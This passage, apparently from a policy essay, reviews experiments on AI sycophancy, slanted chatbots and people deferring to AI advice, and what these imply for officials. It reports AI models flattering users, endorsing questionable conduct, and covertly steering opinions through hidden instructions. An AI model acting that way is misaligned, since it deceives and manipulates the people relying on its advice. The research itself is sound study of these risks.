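Approval influenced participants more when they thought the adviser was objective, and many described approving chatbots as fair or honest. An example from Stanford University (2026) suggests why. A user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Even an official who is wary of compliments could easily mistake an answer like this for analysis.

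The experiments cannot show how approving advice compares with no advice. The results imply that participants in the live chat rated themselves, on average, about 5.2 for being in the right with the approving AI and 4.2 with the disapproving one. If people who consulted nobody would have given themselves 4.2, approval raised the rating by a point, but if they would have given themselves 5.2, approval had no effect and disapproval lowered the rating. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that participants often read neutral replies as approval.

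### Three weeks with the same chatbot

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did test a neutral AI. The team, which included Cheng and Lee, ran five studies using GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their reasoning. For the neutral version, the model wrote an ordinary answer and a second pass removed any approving language.

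The largest study followed 1,364 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family.

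People generally preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (0.19 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions). Ibrahim and colleagues then tested which of the participants' other ratings could account for the difference. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty did not account for the difference. The researchers randomized only the chatbots, so some other reaction to the sycophantic one could have produced both the sense of being understood and the weaker preference for friends and family.

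Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found in the experiments on quarrels may therefore have come from criticism lowering people's conviction. However, in another of the five studies, 391 people talked to a chatbot once, and those with the sycophantic version rated it 0.39 standard deviations higher for providing confidence and clarity about what to do next.

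Sycophancy also seemed to affect how people felt about interacting with others. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. In a study of 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already talked the matter through enough.

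These results look more like the relationships Kwak describes than like persuasion. People can come to prefer an adviser without becoming any surer of their opinions. If the same thing happened in government, the first sign might be a minister who feels she has discussed a decision enough and does not call her skeptical deputy. This is a guess, because the participants were discussing their private lives and the study lasted only three weeks. The chatbots also kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas commercial chatbots increasingly remember them.

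### Thirty decisions, with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had talked to a chatbot with people who had consulted nobody. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty. They took the set from an earlier study so that they could not pick tasks to suit their argument. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. Most involved real payments.

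Each participant read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending the stranger a substantial amount or little to nothing. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes, and participants then made their decision.

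The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered users more than it criticized them in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned toward a higher choice ended up 0.11 standard deviations lower than similar people without AI, and those who had leaned toward a lower choice ended up 0.10 higher. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without AI. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the result was reasonably clear in only ten. In one task, deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee, the gap probably widened.

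The more sycophantic chatbot had different effects:

| Compared with no AI | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations that favored the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 0.22 standard deviations narrower | 0.03 narrower, which could be chance |
| Errors on tasks with a right answer | 0.12 standard deviations smaller | Smaller reduction |
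| Certainty about having chosen well | Up 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations | Larger increase |

The extra sycophancy canceled nearly all of the depolarization. The more sycophantic chatbot also made participants more certain but apparently improved their accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not significant in every version of the analysis. An official who judged chatbots by how confident they made her would therefore wrongly choose the more sycophantic one.

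Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other language models on the opening messages of the tasks. All of them favored the user's leaning, but none as strongly as the more sycophantic chatbot, and sycophancy had not clearly risen since 2024.

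Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% wrongly expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Only six experts predicted both that the chatbot would bring these people closer together and that its sycophancy would work against this.

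Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot. Someone who leans toward investing heavily has probably thought mostly of reasons to invest, so one risk she overlooked may affect her more than several arguments she already knew. The formal models allow for this, since more than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised pointed against the user's leaning.

The size and meaning of the depolarization are uncertain, partly because people in three tasks could only choose between two options. Most of them would have followed their leaning without advice, so advice had much more room to move them away from it than toward it. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured confidence instead of choices in those tasks, the overall depolarization fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

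The more important reason is that only seven of the thirty tasks had objectively correct answers. Errors were smaller on those seven, which suggests that the chatbot helped. On the others, such as deciding how much money to redistribute from a winner to a loser, it may have mentioned things people had overlooked, or it may have drawn everyone toward its own usual answer. The experiment rules out strong polarization in these tasks, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot's trained framing influenced people's answers.

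### Why the experiments disagree

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that because Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot built to agree with one built to disagree, their study shows that AI can persuade people but not how AI advice compares with no advice. They also object that earlier studies mostly measured beliefs and attitudes in a few areas, not actual choices across many. They also cite a study by Steve Rathje and co-authors on four divisive political issues. By their account, standard models did not change participants' attitudes, while models built to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did.

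Cheng and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their paper contains a partial answer. The approving chatbot in the live chat endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so it was a realistic adviser, even if the disapproving one was not. The three-week study also shows that some effects remain when the comparison is a neutral AI, but these mostly concern how people feel about the chatbot and about other people.

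The results also differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. In the thirty tasks, participants who used the ordinary chatbot chose more moderately and grew more confident that their final choice was right, but not that their initial leaning had been. Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge something they had already done, so they had no new choice in which to apply what they had learned.

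The subject of the conversation probably matters most. When a user asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, and the user has a reputation to defend. By contrast, a chatbot can calculate an estimated tax bill itself, and the answer doesn't reflect on anyone's character. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may be more harmful when people's identity or ego is involved.

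Officials make both kinds of decision. A bank supervisor estimating the losses on a new type of loan has a task similar to the set ones, and even a somewhat sycophantic chatbot might help her. If the loans fail and she has to decide whether she was wrong to approve them, she is more like someone who has quarreled with a friend. An experiment could test this by giving the same people both kinds of decision, with sycophantic advice, neutral advice or none.

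The findings also seem to conflict on whether people want sycophancy. In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one. The two results are compatible if people enjoy some approval but already get as much as they want from ordinary models. People may also want less approval when money depends on the answer.

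The most important result for capture from the thirty tasks may be that both groups moved away from their initial leanings. In an agency whose staff share an outlook and whose work resembles these tasks, an ordinary chatbot would slightly weaken that outlook. Whether that brought the staff closer to the public interest would depend on what the chatbot told them.

### Asking instead of telling

How users phrase a request can affect how sycophantic a chatbot is. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into ten statements, which varied in whether they affirmed or denied the claim, how certain the speaker was, and whether the speaker was "I" or "the user". For the question of whether couples with the same mother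 tongue have stronger bonds, the statements included the plain claim that they do, "I believe" that they do, and "I am convinced" that they do.

The researchers put all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale. Models were most sycophantic when the user claimed to be convinced, and somewhat more so when the claim began with "I" than with "the user". GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than the two newer models.

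Dubois and colleagues then compared ways to reduce sycophancy in response to statements. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered it by 0.62 on a log-odds scale. Telling the model to turn the statement into a question before answering lowered it by 0.97. Having a separate model rewrite the statement as a question, so that the answering model saw only the question, lowered it by 1.68.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, support part of this with a different measure and six models. They also found that sycophancy rises with the user's commitment to a claim. Instructions against sycophancy reduced it only moderately and sometimes made it worse. It fell close to zero when models were asked to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and the models still responded to genuine evidence.

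An official can take this precaution with little effort by asking "Will this rule reduce lending to small firms?" instead of writing that she is convinced it will. The most confident officials are probably the least likely to remember to do this, so her office could have software automatically rewrite requests as questions. The UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, recommends that developers build a similar step into their products.

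Dubois and colleagues tested the precaution only on single answers to artificial prompts, and in a longer conversation the official's opinion may come out anyway. Models graded the answers, and most scored low for sycophancy to begin with. The researchers did not measure what anyone decided after reading the answers.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the suggested opening message ended with a statement such as "I'm leaning toward sending a substantial amount", which tends to invite sycophancy. The ordinary chatbot still depolarized choices, and did so more than the more sycophantic version, so asking a neutral question might make the advice even more useful. But rewording the question would not remove framing that the model learned in training.

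### Managers and people with staff

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, not ministers, regulators or judges, and mostly took part in single short sessions. Few would have had staff or long-standing advisers to consult about the questions they discussed. Powerful people may be better protected because others check their decisions, or more exposed if their staff already agree with them too readily and the chatbot adds to that agreement.

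In an experiment reported in *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, writes that participants first saw a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast. Half of them then discussed the question with other participants, and the other half consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

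The result is weak evidence about accuracy, although it seems to contradict the accuracy gains among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. Every forecast was about Nvidia's share price over a similar period, so the experiment in effect tested accuracy only once. An unexpected rise in the price could have made the optimists' forecasts more accurate. The effects on optimism and confidence do not have this problem.

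The experiment did not isolate the effect of sycophancy either. In the summary that Ethical Psychology (2025) reproduces, the researchers suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers reassured the executives, while colleagues supplied useful skepticism. If that is right, the harm came from losing the colleagues' skepticism, and an AI that did not flatter could have caused it too. The finding supports using a chatbot alongside human advisers, but no group in the experiment used both.

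Harvard Business Review's *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (2025) describes one company whose executives brought ChatGPT into their meetings, including one on whether to close their factories. The executives had worked together for decades and knew that this gave them blind spots. ChatGPT's long lists of options slowed the discussion and raised points the team might have missed. The trial had only one team and no comparison group, so nobody can know whether the decisions improved. The BCG Henderson Institute, which was involved in the trial, points out that executives outside the laboratory face shifting, poorly defined problems, often with too little data or the wrong data. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, began with a clear description of each task and had to answer two questions correctly to show that they understood it.

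## Experiments on slanted wording and on deference to AI

When an official asks a chatbot a neutral question, she gives it no opinion to agree with, but its answer can still be slanted by framing it learned in training. She may also accept the answer without checking it, whichever way it leans. Researchers have studied slanted answers mostly by adding the slant themselves, and unchecked reliance by giving people an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

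### How a slant can enter unnoticed

Suppose a housing minister asks a model how to bring down rents. If its training data contains far more articles about rent subsidies than about planning law, the model will tend to mention subsidies first. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes the same process for social stereotypes, which models learn from their training data and can repeat in hiring recommendations. Training on scored answers can then magnify whatever the raters prefer.

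Written guidelines can also slant a model's answers. A developer may tell the model to give both sides of contested political questions, but someone has to decide which questions are contested. If building on protected land counts as contested and subsidizing tenants does not, a minister who asks about housing will read the objections to building but not the objections to subsidies. Every minister who asked would get an answer that leaned toward subsidies, even though nobody in this example wanted a particular housing policy.

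### Slants planted by researchers

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a slanted model in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant instructed to favor one side, and others had no such assistant. The assistant shifted both the opinions that 500 independent judges saw in the posts and the writers' own opinions in a survey afterwards.

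The writers might simply have learned new arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in one of two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favor of testing, which they could accept by pressing Tab. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without help.

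On a five-point scale, people with the autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people in the control group did. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so learning new arguments cannot explain the whole shift. About 30% of those with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions also shifted.

The other experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote with slanted suggestions from GPT-4, and their opinions again moved toward the model's side, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and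 balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the model's arguments may come to mind more easily. An official who drafts speeches with a slanted tool could be influenced in the same way, although she would probably know more about her subject than the participants did. The experiments also measured only short-term changes.

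Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, set a task closer to government. They asked 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city mayor and divide the remaining funds among four services. Participants showed their plan to a chatbot, discussed it and then made a final decision. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The table shows how people changed their plans when the model's politics were opposed to their own:

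| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points (could be chance) |

Some of these people might have revised their plans after talking to any chatbot. But users of the slanted models made clearly different changes from users of the neutral model in 12 of 16 comparisons.

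The same people also discussed political topics they knew little about. On topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage (marriage that is harder to dissolve), the liberal model roughly doubled the odds of a more liberal change of opinion among both Democrats and Republicans, which is the effect a fixed slant should have.

The slanted models used persuasion techniques similar to the neutral one's but emphasized different things. The conservative model emphasized the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one emphasized equality and vulnerable residents. An official watching for pushy language could therefore miss the slant.

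About 54% of people who used a slanted model recognized that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. This is weaker evidence than the failed warnings in Williams-Ceci's experiment, because people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and the groups were small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less influenced in a few comparisons.

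The neutral model moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on two topics that liberals usually support, apartment building and a 1900 wildlife law, although nobody had designed it to. GPT-3.5 may have had a slant of its own. But participants mostly began by asking what the topic was, and they may have liked the wildlife law once they knew what it did. When a model that nobody has deliberately slanted changes an official's mind, it is similarly unclear whether the model was biased or just informed her.

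The mayors were spending imaginary money, and the essay writers only reported opinions. Decisions about real money may be harder to influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made real donation decisions after talking to an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. They found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it gave them more facts, but average donations did not differ. Some people could still have given more and others less, which would leave the average unchanged.

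### Slants measured in current models

The planted slants came from explicit instructions, so they don't show how far ordinary models lean. Researchers usually measure that by giving a model a political questionnaire. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reviews many such audits and notes that they often find a left-liberal tilt, though the result varies with the topic, wording and model.

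Part of this tilt may be sycophancy, in which a model infers from the questions what kind of person is asking and answers to suit them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three standard political tests to six leading models and changed only what the asker said about their identity. The 30,990 answers varied with the asker in ways a fixed ideology could not explain. Only the part of the tilt that stays the same whoever asks would count as trained framing.

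*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) reports partisan bias rates above 91% for all six leading models it tested. Neutral, natural prompts produced more bias than prompts meant to provoke it. However, the study examined how models associate parties and politicians with various qualities, which is quite different from advising a minister on a tax.

Requests for help with writing are closer to what an official's staff might ask for. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates drawn from real conversations to make 2,490,576 prompts. It defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue, but notes that people would want a consistent stance on some issues. So an auditor who finds a slant must still say what an acceptable answer would be, much as Carpenter and Moss require anyone alleging capture to say what the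 public interest is.

Business advice can be slanted too. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested models on seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly recommended standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, helping workers over replacing them, and long-term plans over short-term ones. Levina (2026) writes that across thousands of simulations the models almost always picked the same fashionable strategies, whatever the company's situation. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers comparing a model to a "freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". Such advice could push many companies toward the same strategy, but it is hard to name anyone who would gain from it.

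The obvious beneficiaries of a slant toward AI itself are AI companies. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly ranked AI first. Because that could sometimes be good advice, the researchers also designed comparisons that are easier to check, such as asking models to estimate salaries for two jobs whose descriptions differ only in the title. If a ministry asked such a model how to spend its research budget, AI companies could gain even if none of them had told the model to favor AI.

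These audits measured what models write, not what people do after reading it. They also used different scales from the planted-slant experiments, so the results can't soundly be combined to estimate how much current models influence officials' decisions.

### Accepting wrong answers

Even a model with no slant makes mistakes, and a user who has stopped checking will adopt them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with deliberately handing over part of a task, such as by using a calculator.

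In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two-thirds of the participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

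People consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Participants with AI were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and those who had faced more wrong answers were not clearly less confident.

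The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, so someone who already believed the ball cost 10 cents would count as following its advice. The fall in accuracy, a better guide, was 14 points across all the puzzles with a faulty assistant, including those on which people didn't consult it. If the assistant had no effect when people didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points when they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

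In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it:

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after consulting the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the AI | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle with no AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
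| Solved the puzzle when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. They also made people better at solving puzzles alone, so people still scored about 19 points lower with a faulty assistant than without one, compared with 12 points lower for people without payment or feedback. These gaps are imprecise because each person solved only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm.

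Officials seldom get such quick feedback. A supervisor who approves a bank's risk model on an AI's advice may wait years to learn whether the advice was sound. Deadlines could make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but a 30-second limit in the remaining experiment mainly made them less accurate in general. People under the limit followed wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72% against 75%).

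People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and in the first experiment people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. None of this shows how experts behave in their own field. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and co-authors, which reports that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI when performing endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it. An official who lost skill this way would also find it harder to recognize bad advice.

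*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a similar spiral among software engineering students. Some stopped evaluating the AI's output and then relied on it more. One student who had used AI for unfamiliar parts of a project found it hard to tell whether its many changes were on the right track. Another was ashamed of depending on it. These are a few students' own accounts, so they illustrate how reliance can reinforce itself but don't establish how often this happens.

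AI advice may also discourage people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even though the available advice was usually wrong and participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. For an official, "I don't know" often means sending a proposal back for more evidence. If she consults a model that always gives an answer, she may approve or reject the proposal too early.

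### Do users of the same model become more alike?

If many officials consult one model, their decisions could become more similar. The evidence for this is stronger when people let the AI choose for them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that AI agents choosing for people made less distinctive and less diverse choices than those people made themselves. Personalizing the agents mostly did little to preserve the differences between people.

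Discussion with a model need not have this effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a model and then wrote advice on it. Their wording was closer to their own conversation than to another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, and different people's advice did not become more alike. However, the participants' values shifted temporarily toward more personal concerns, so a model may change what many people give weight to without leading them all to the same conclusion.

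Using several models may not restore much variety. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that, on a task with no correct answer, models' choices matched one another better than they matched readers' choices. It also cites research in which models' errors grew more alike as models became more capable. An agency that got the same answer from five models might therefore have far fewer than five independent opinions.

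In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap between people with opposite leanings could have narrowed because of better information, a pull toward the chatbot's usual answer, or both. A simple formula shows why the narrowing alone cannot settle this:

final choice = (1 − k) × choice without advice + k × m,

where m is the choice toward which the advice draws people and k is how far they move toward it. The gap between the two groups shrinks by the share k, whatever m is. In the experiment the gap fell from 1.03 to 0.81 standard deviations, so k was about 0.21. The narrowing therefore reveals the strength of the pull but not its destination. When people divide money with a stranger, for example, m could be a carefully reasoned amount or just the model's habit of suggesting an even split.

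The average choice is more informative about m, because it moves toward m. In the pooled results, the two groups moved toward each other by nearly equal amounts, which suggests a pull toward the middle. But the pool covers thirty tasks, and upward pulls in some could cancel downward pulls in others.

Errors shrank on tasks with right answers, which supports better information as an explanation for the narrowing. People who had misunderstood a task at first also seemed to move more (0.36 against 0.19 standard deviations), though that difference could be chance. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the narrowing, which was no greater in tasks where people took longer. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference in narrowing between tasks with right answers and tasks without them. People may still have been pulled in the same direction on tasks with no right answer to check against.

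Their design could support a more direct test because they randomly assigned conversations to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Researchers could give each model every task without stating a leaning, then see whether its users moved toward its answer. If users of the two models moved toward different answers when the facts were the same, the models themselves would be causing the difference. Researchers could also check whether people moved toward the model's answer when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's results already show that people can follow a model's wrong answer, so both explanations may be partly right.

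### When deference is reasonable

It is rational to follow a source that is usually more accurate than oneself, as people do when they trust a map or a doctor. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* identifies this as a central obstacle to studying reliance on AI. Someone who adopts a good adviser's answer without checking it may be dividing work sensibly, even when the answer is wrong.

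Shaw and Nave's own numbers support this reply. Their assistant was set to be wrong on about half of the puzzles, but participants who had access to it still solved about (71.0 + 31.5) ÷ 2 = 51% of them, against 46% for those without it. If they had behaved in the same way with a better or worse assistant, access would have helped whenever

71.0p + 31.5 × (1 − p) > 45.8,

where p is the share of puzzles on which the assistant is right. This holds for any p above about 36%, and current models do far better than that on such puzzles. The participants would have gained more by spotting the wrong answers, but relying on the assistant was better than not having it.

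Officials' alternatives to AI advice are also imperfect. An agency that relies on banks' own models, as the SEC did, might become less dependent on the industry by consulting an AI, so reliance on an AI is not by itself a sign of capture.

Advice that makes decisions more accurate can still shift them in someone else's favor. Suppose a regulator working alone misjudges 20 of 100 applications, wrongly approving ten and wrongly rejecting ten. With a model's advice she misjudges only four, but wrongly approves all of them. She now makes a fifth as many mistakes but approves four applications too many, whereas before she approved the right number. The applicants as a group are better off, and the public may well be too. Whether this counts as capture depends on whether her decisions should be compared with her old record or with the decisions she ought to have made.

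The argument from accuracy does not apply to questions of value, such as how much inflation to accept in exchange for higher incomes. Even on factual questions, an official needs a way to find out when the model has become unreliable, which is difficult if her staff no longer work through any cases themselves.

Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. People who commit to an answer first can still change it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad and then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. For a random sample of cases, an agency could have its staff record a decision before consulting the model. This would show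 how often the model changed their decisions and in which direction, and outside reviewers could judge whether the changes were improvements.

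## What is known of AI use by the public, officials and executives

Chatbot companies hold records of conversations in which people ask about matters they care about, whereas participants in experiments usually have little at stake in a chatbot's answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million such conversations, all held with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The evidence on ministers, regulators and chief executives is much thinner and consists mostly of surveys, interviews and a few released chat logs.

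### Conversations with Claude

The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could harm the user: distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments and distorted actions. For example, a user might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Her belief is distorted if Claude leaves her thinking the forest is only scrubland. Her value judgment is distorted if Claude leads her, without her noticing, to put economic need above nature when her own values put nature first. Her action is distorted if she runs short of time, lets Claude write her comment to the planners and submits one that doesn't express her view.

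A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what she did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They compare this to a doctor's power to mislead a patient. The doctor has that power because he knows more than she does and controls her prescriptions, even if he never uses it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest for each risk on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". It also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

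| Risk | What a severe case involves | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user hands moral judgment over to Claude | Lower, but above 0.01% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Lower, but above 0.01% | 0.018% |

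(The last column also counts conversations with only moderate potential.)

Severe potential for each of these harms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Rates this low are sensitive to rating errors. Opus came within one step of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four steps, and a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one step. If Opus wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, these errors would account for about a quarter of the 0.076%. But Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a user who comes to harm may never go back and tell Claude. Their finding of no actual distortion of value judgments is only weakly reassuring for the same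 reason, since a user who had adopted Claude's verdict on a colleague would have had to notice this and mention it in the same conversation.

Sycophancy was the most common cause of risk to users' beliefs. Claude agreed emphatically with a user's theory, and the user built on that agreement to expand the theory, much as in the spirals Chandra and colleagues simulated. Claude rarely invented facts in these conversations, and most users were actively looking for confirmation.

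In rare cases, users treated Claude as a superior. They asked its permission for everyday decisions, told it that it knew better than they did, or addressed it as "Master". The most common pattern was milder, with users asking Claude for direction as an expert or mentor. An AI adviser in a ministry would have much the same role. Actual harm was more common where users deferred more, though Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an expert is often sensible. The category also includes the reverse behaviour, since in its second most common pattern users made Claude address them as "Master".

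The share of conversations with at least moderate potential for harm varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. It was about 5% for society and culture, perhaps the closest category to public policy.

None of these figures measures capture, because the study tests whether users depart from their own values, not whether officials depart from the interest of the people they serve. A regulator who likes banks, has her facts right and acts on her convictions would pass all three tests even if she served the public badly. The method could also miss framing that comes from training, since one Claude model rated the answers of others and might not detect a slant they all shared.

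### A rise over time, and better ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with at least moderate potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

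The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change of model alone should have caused a sudden jump. People also asked more often about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users may rate a conversation to complain about one, which would leave troubled conversations as a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

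Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for each kind of harm. Even users who had apparently come to hold a false belief rated the conversation above average. Ratings were well below average when users had adopted Claude's judgments or acted on its advice, often because they regretted doing so. People disliked harm they noticed, but someone who holds a false belief thinks it is true. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful answer.

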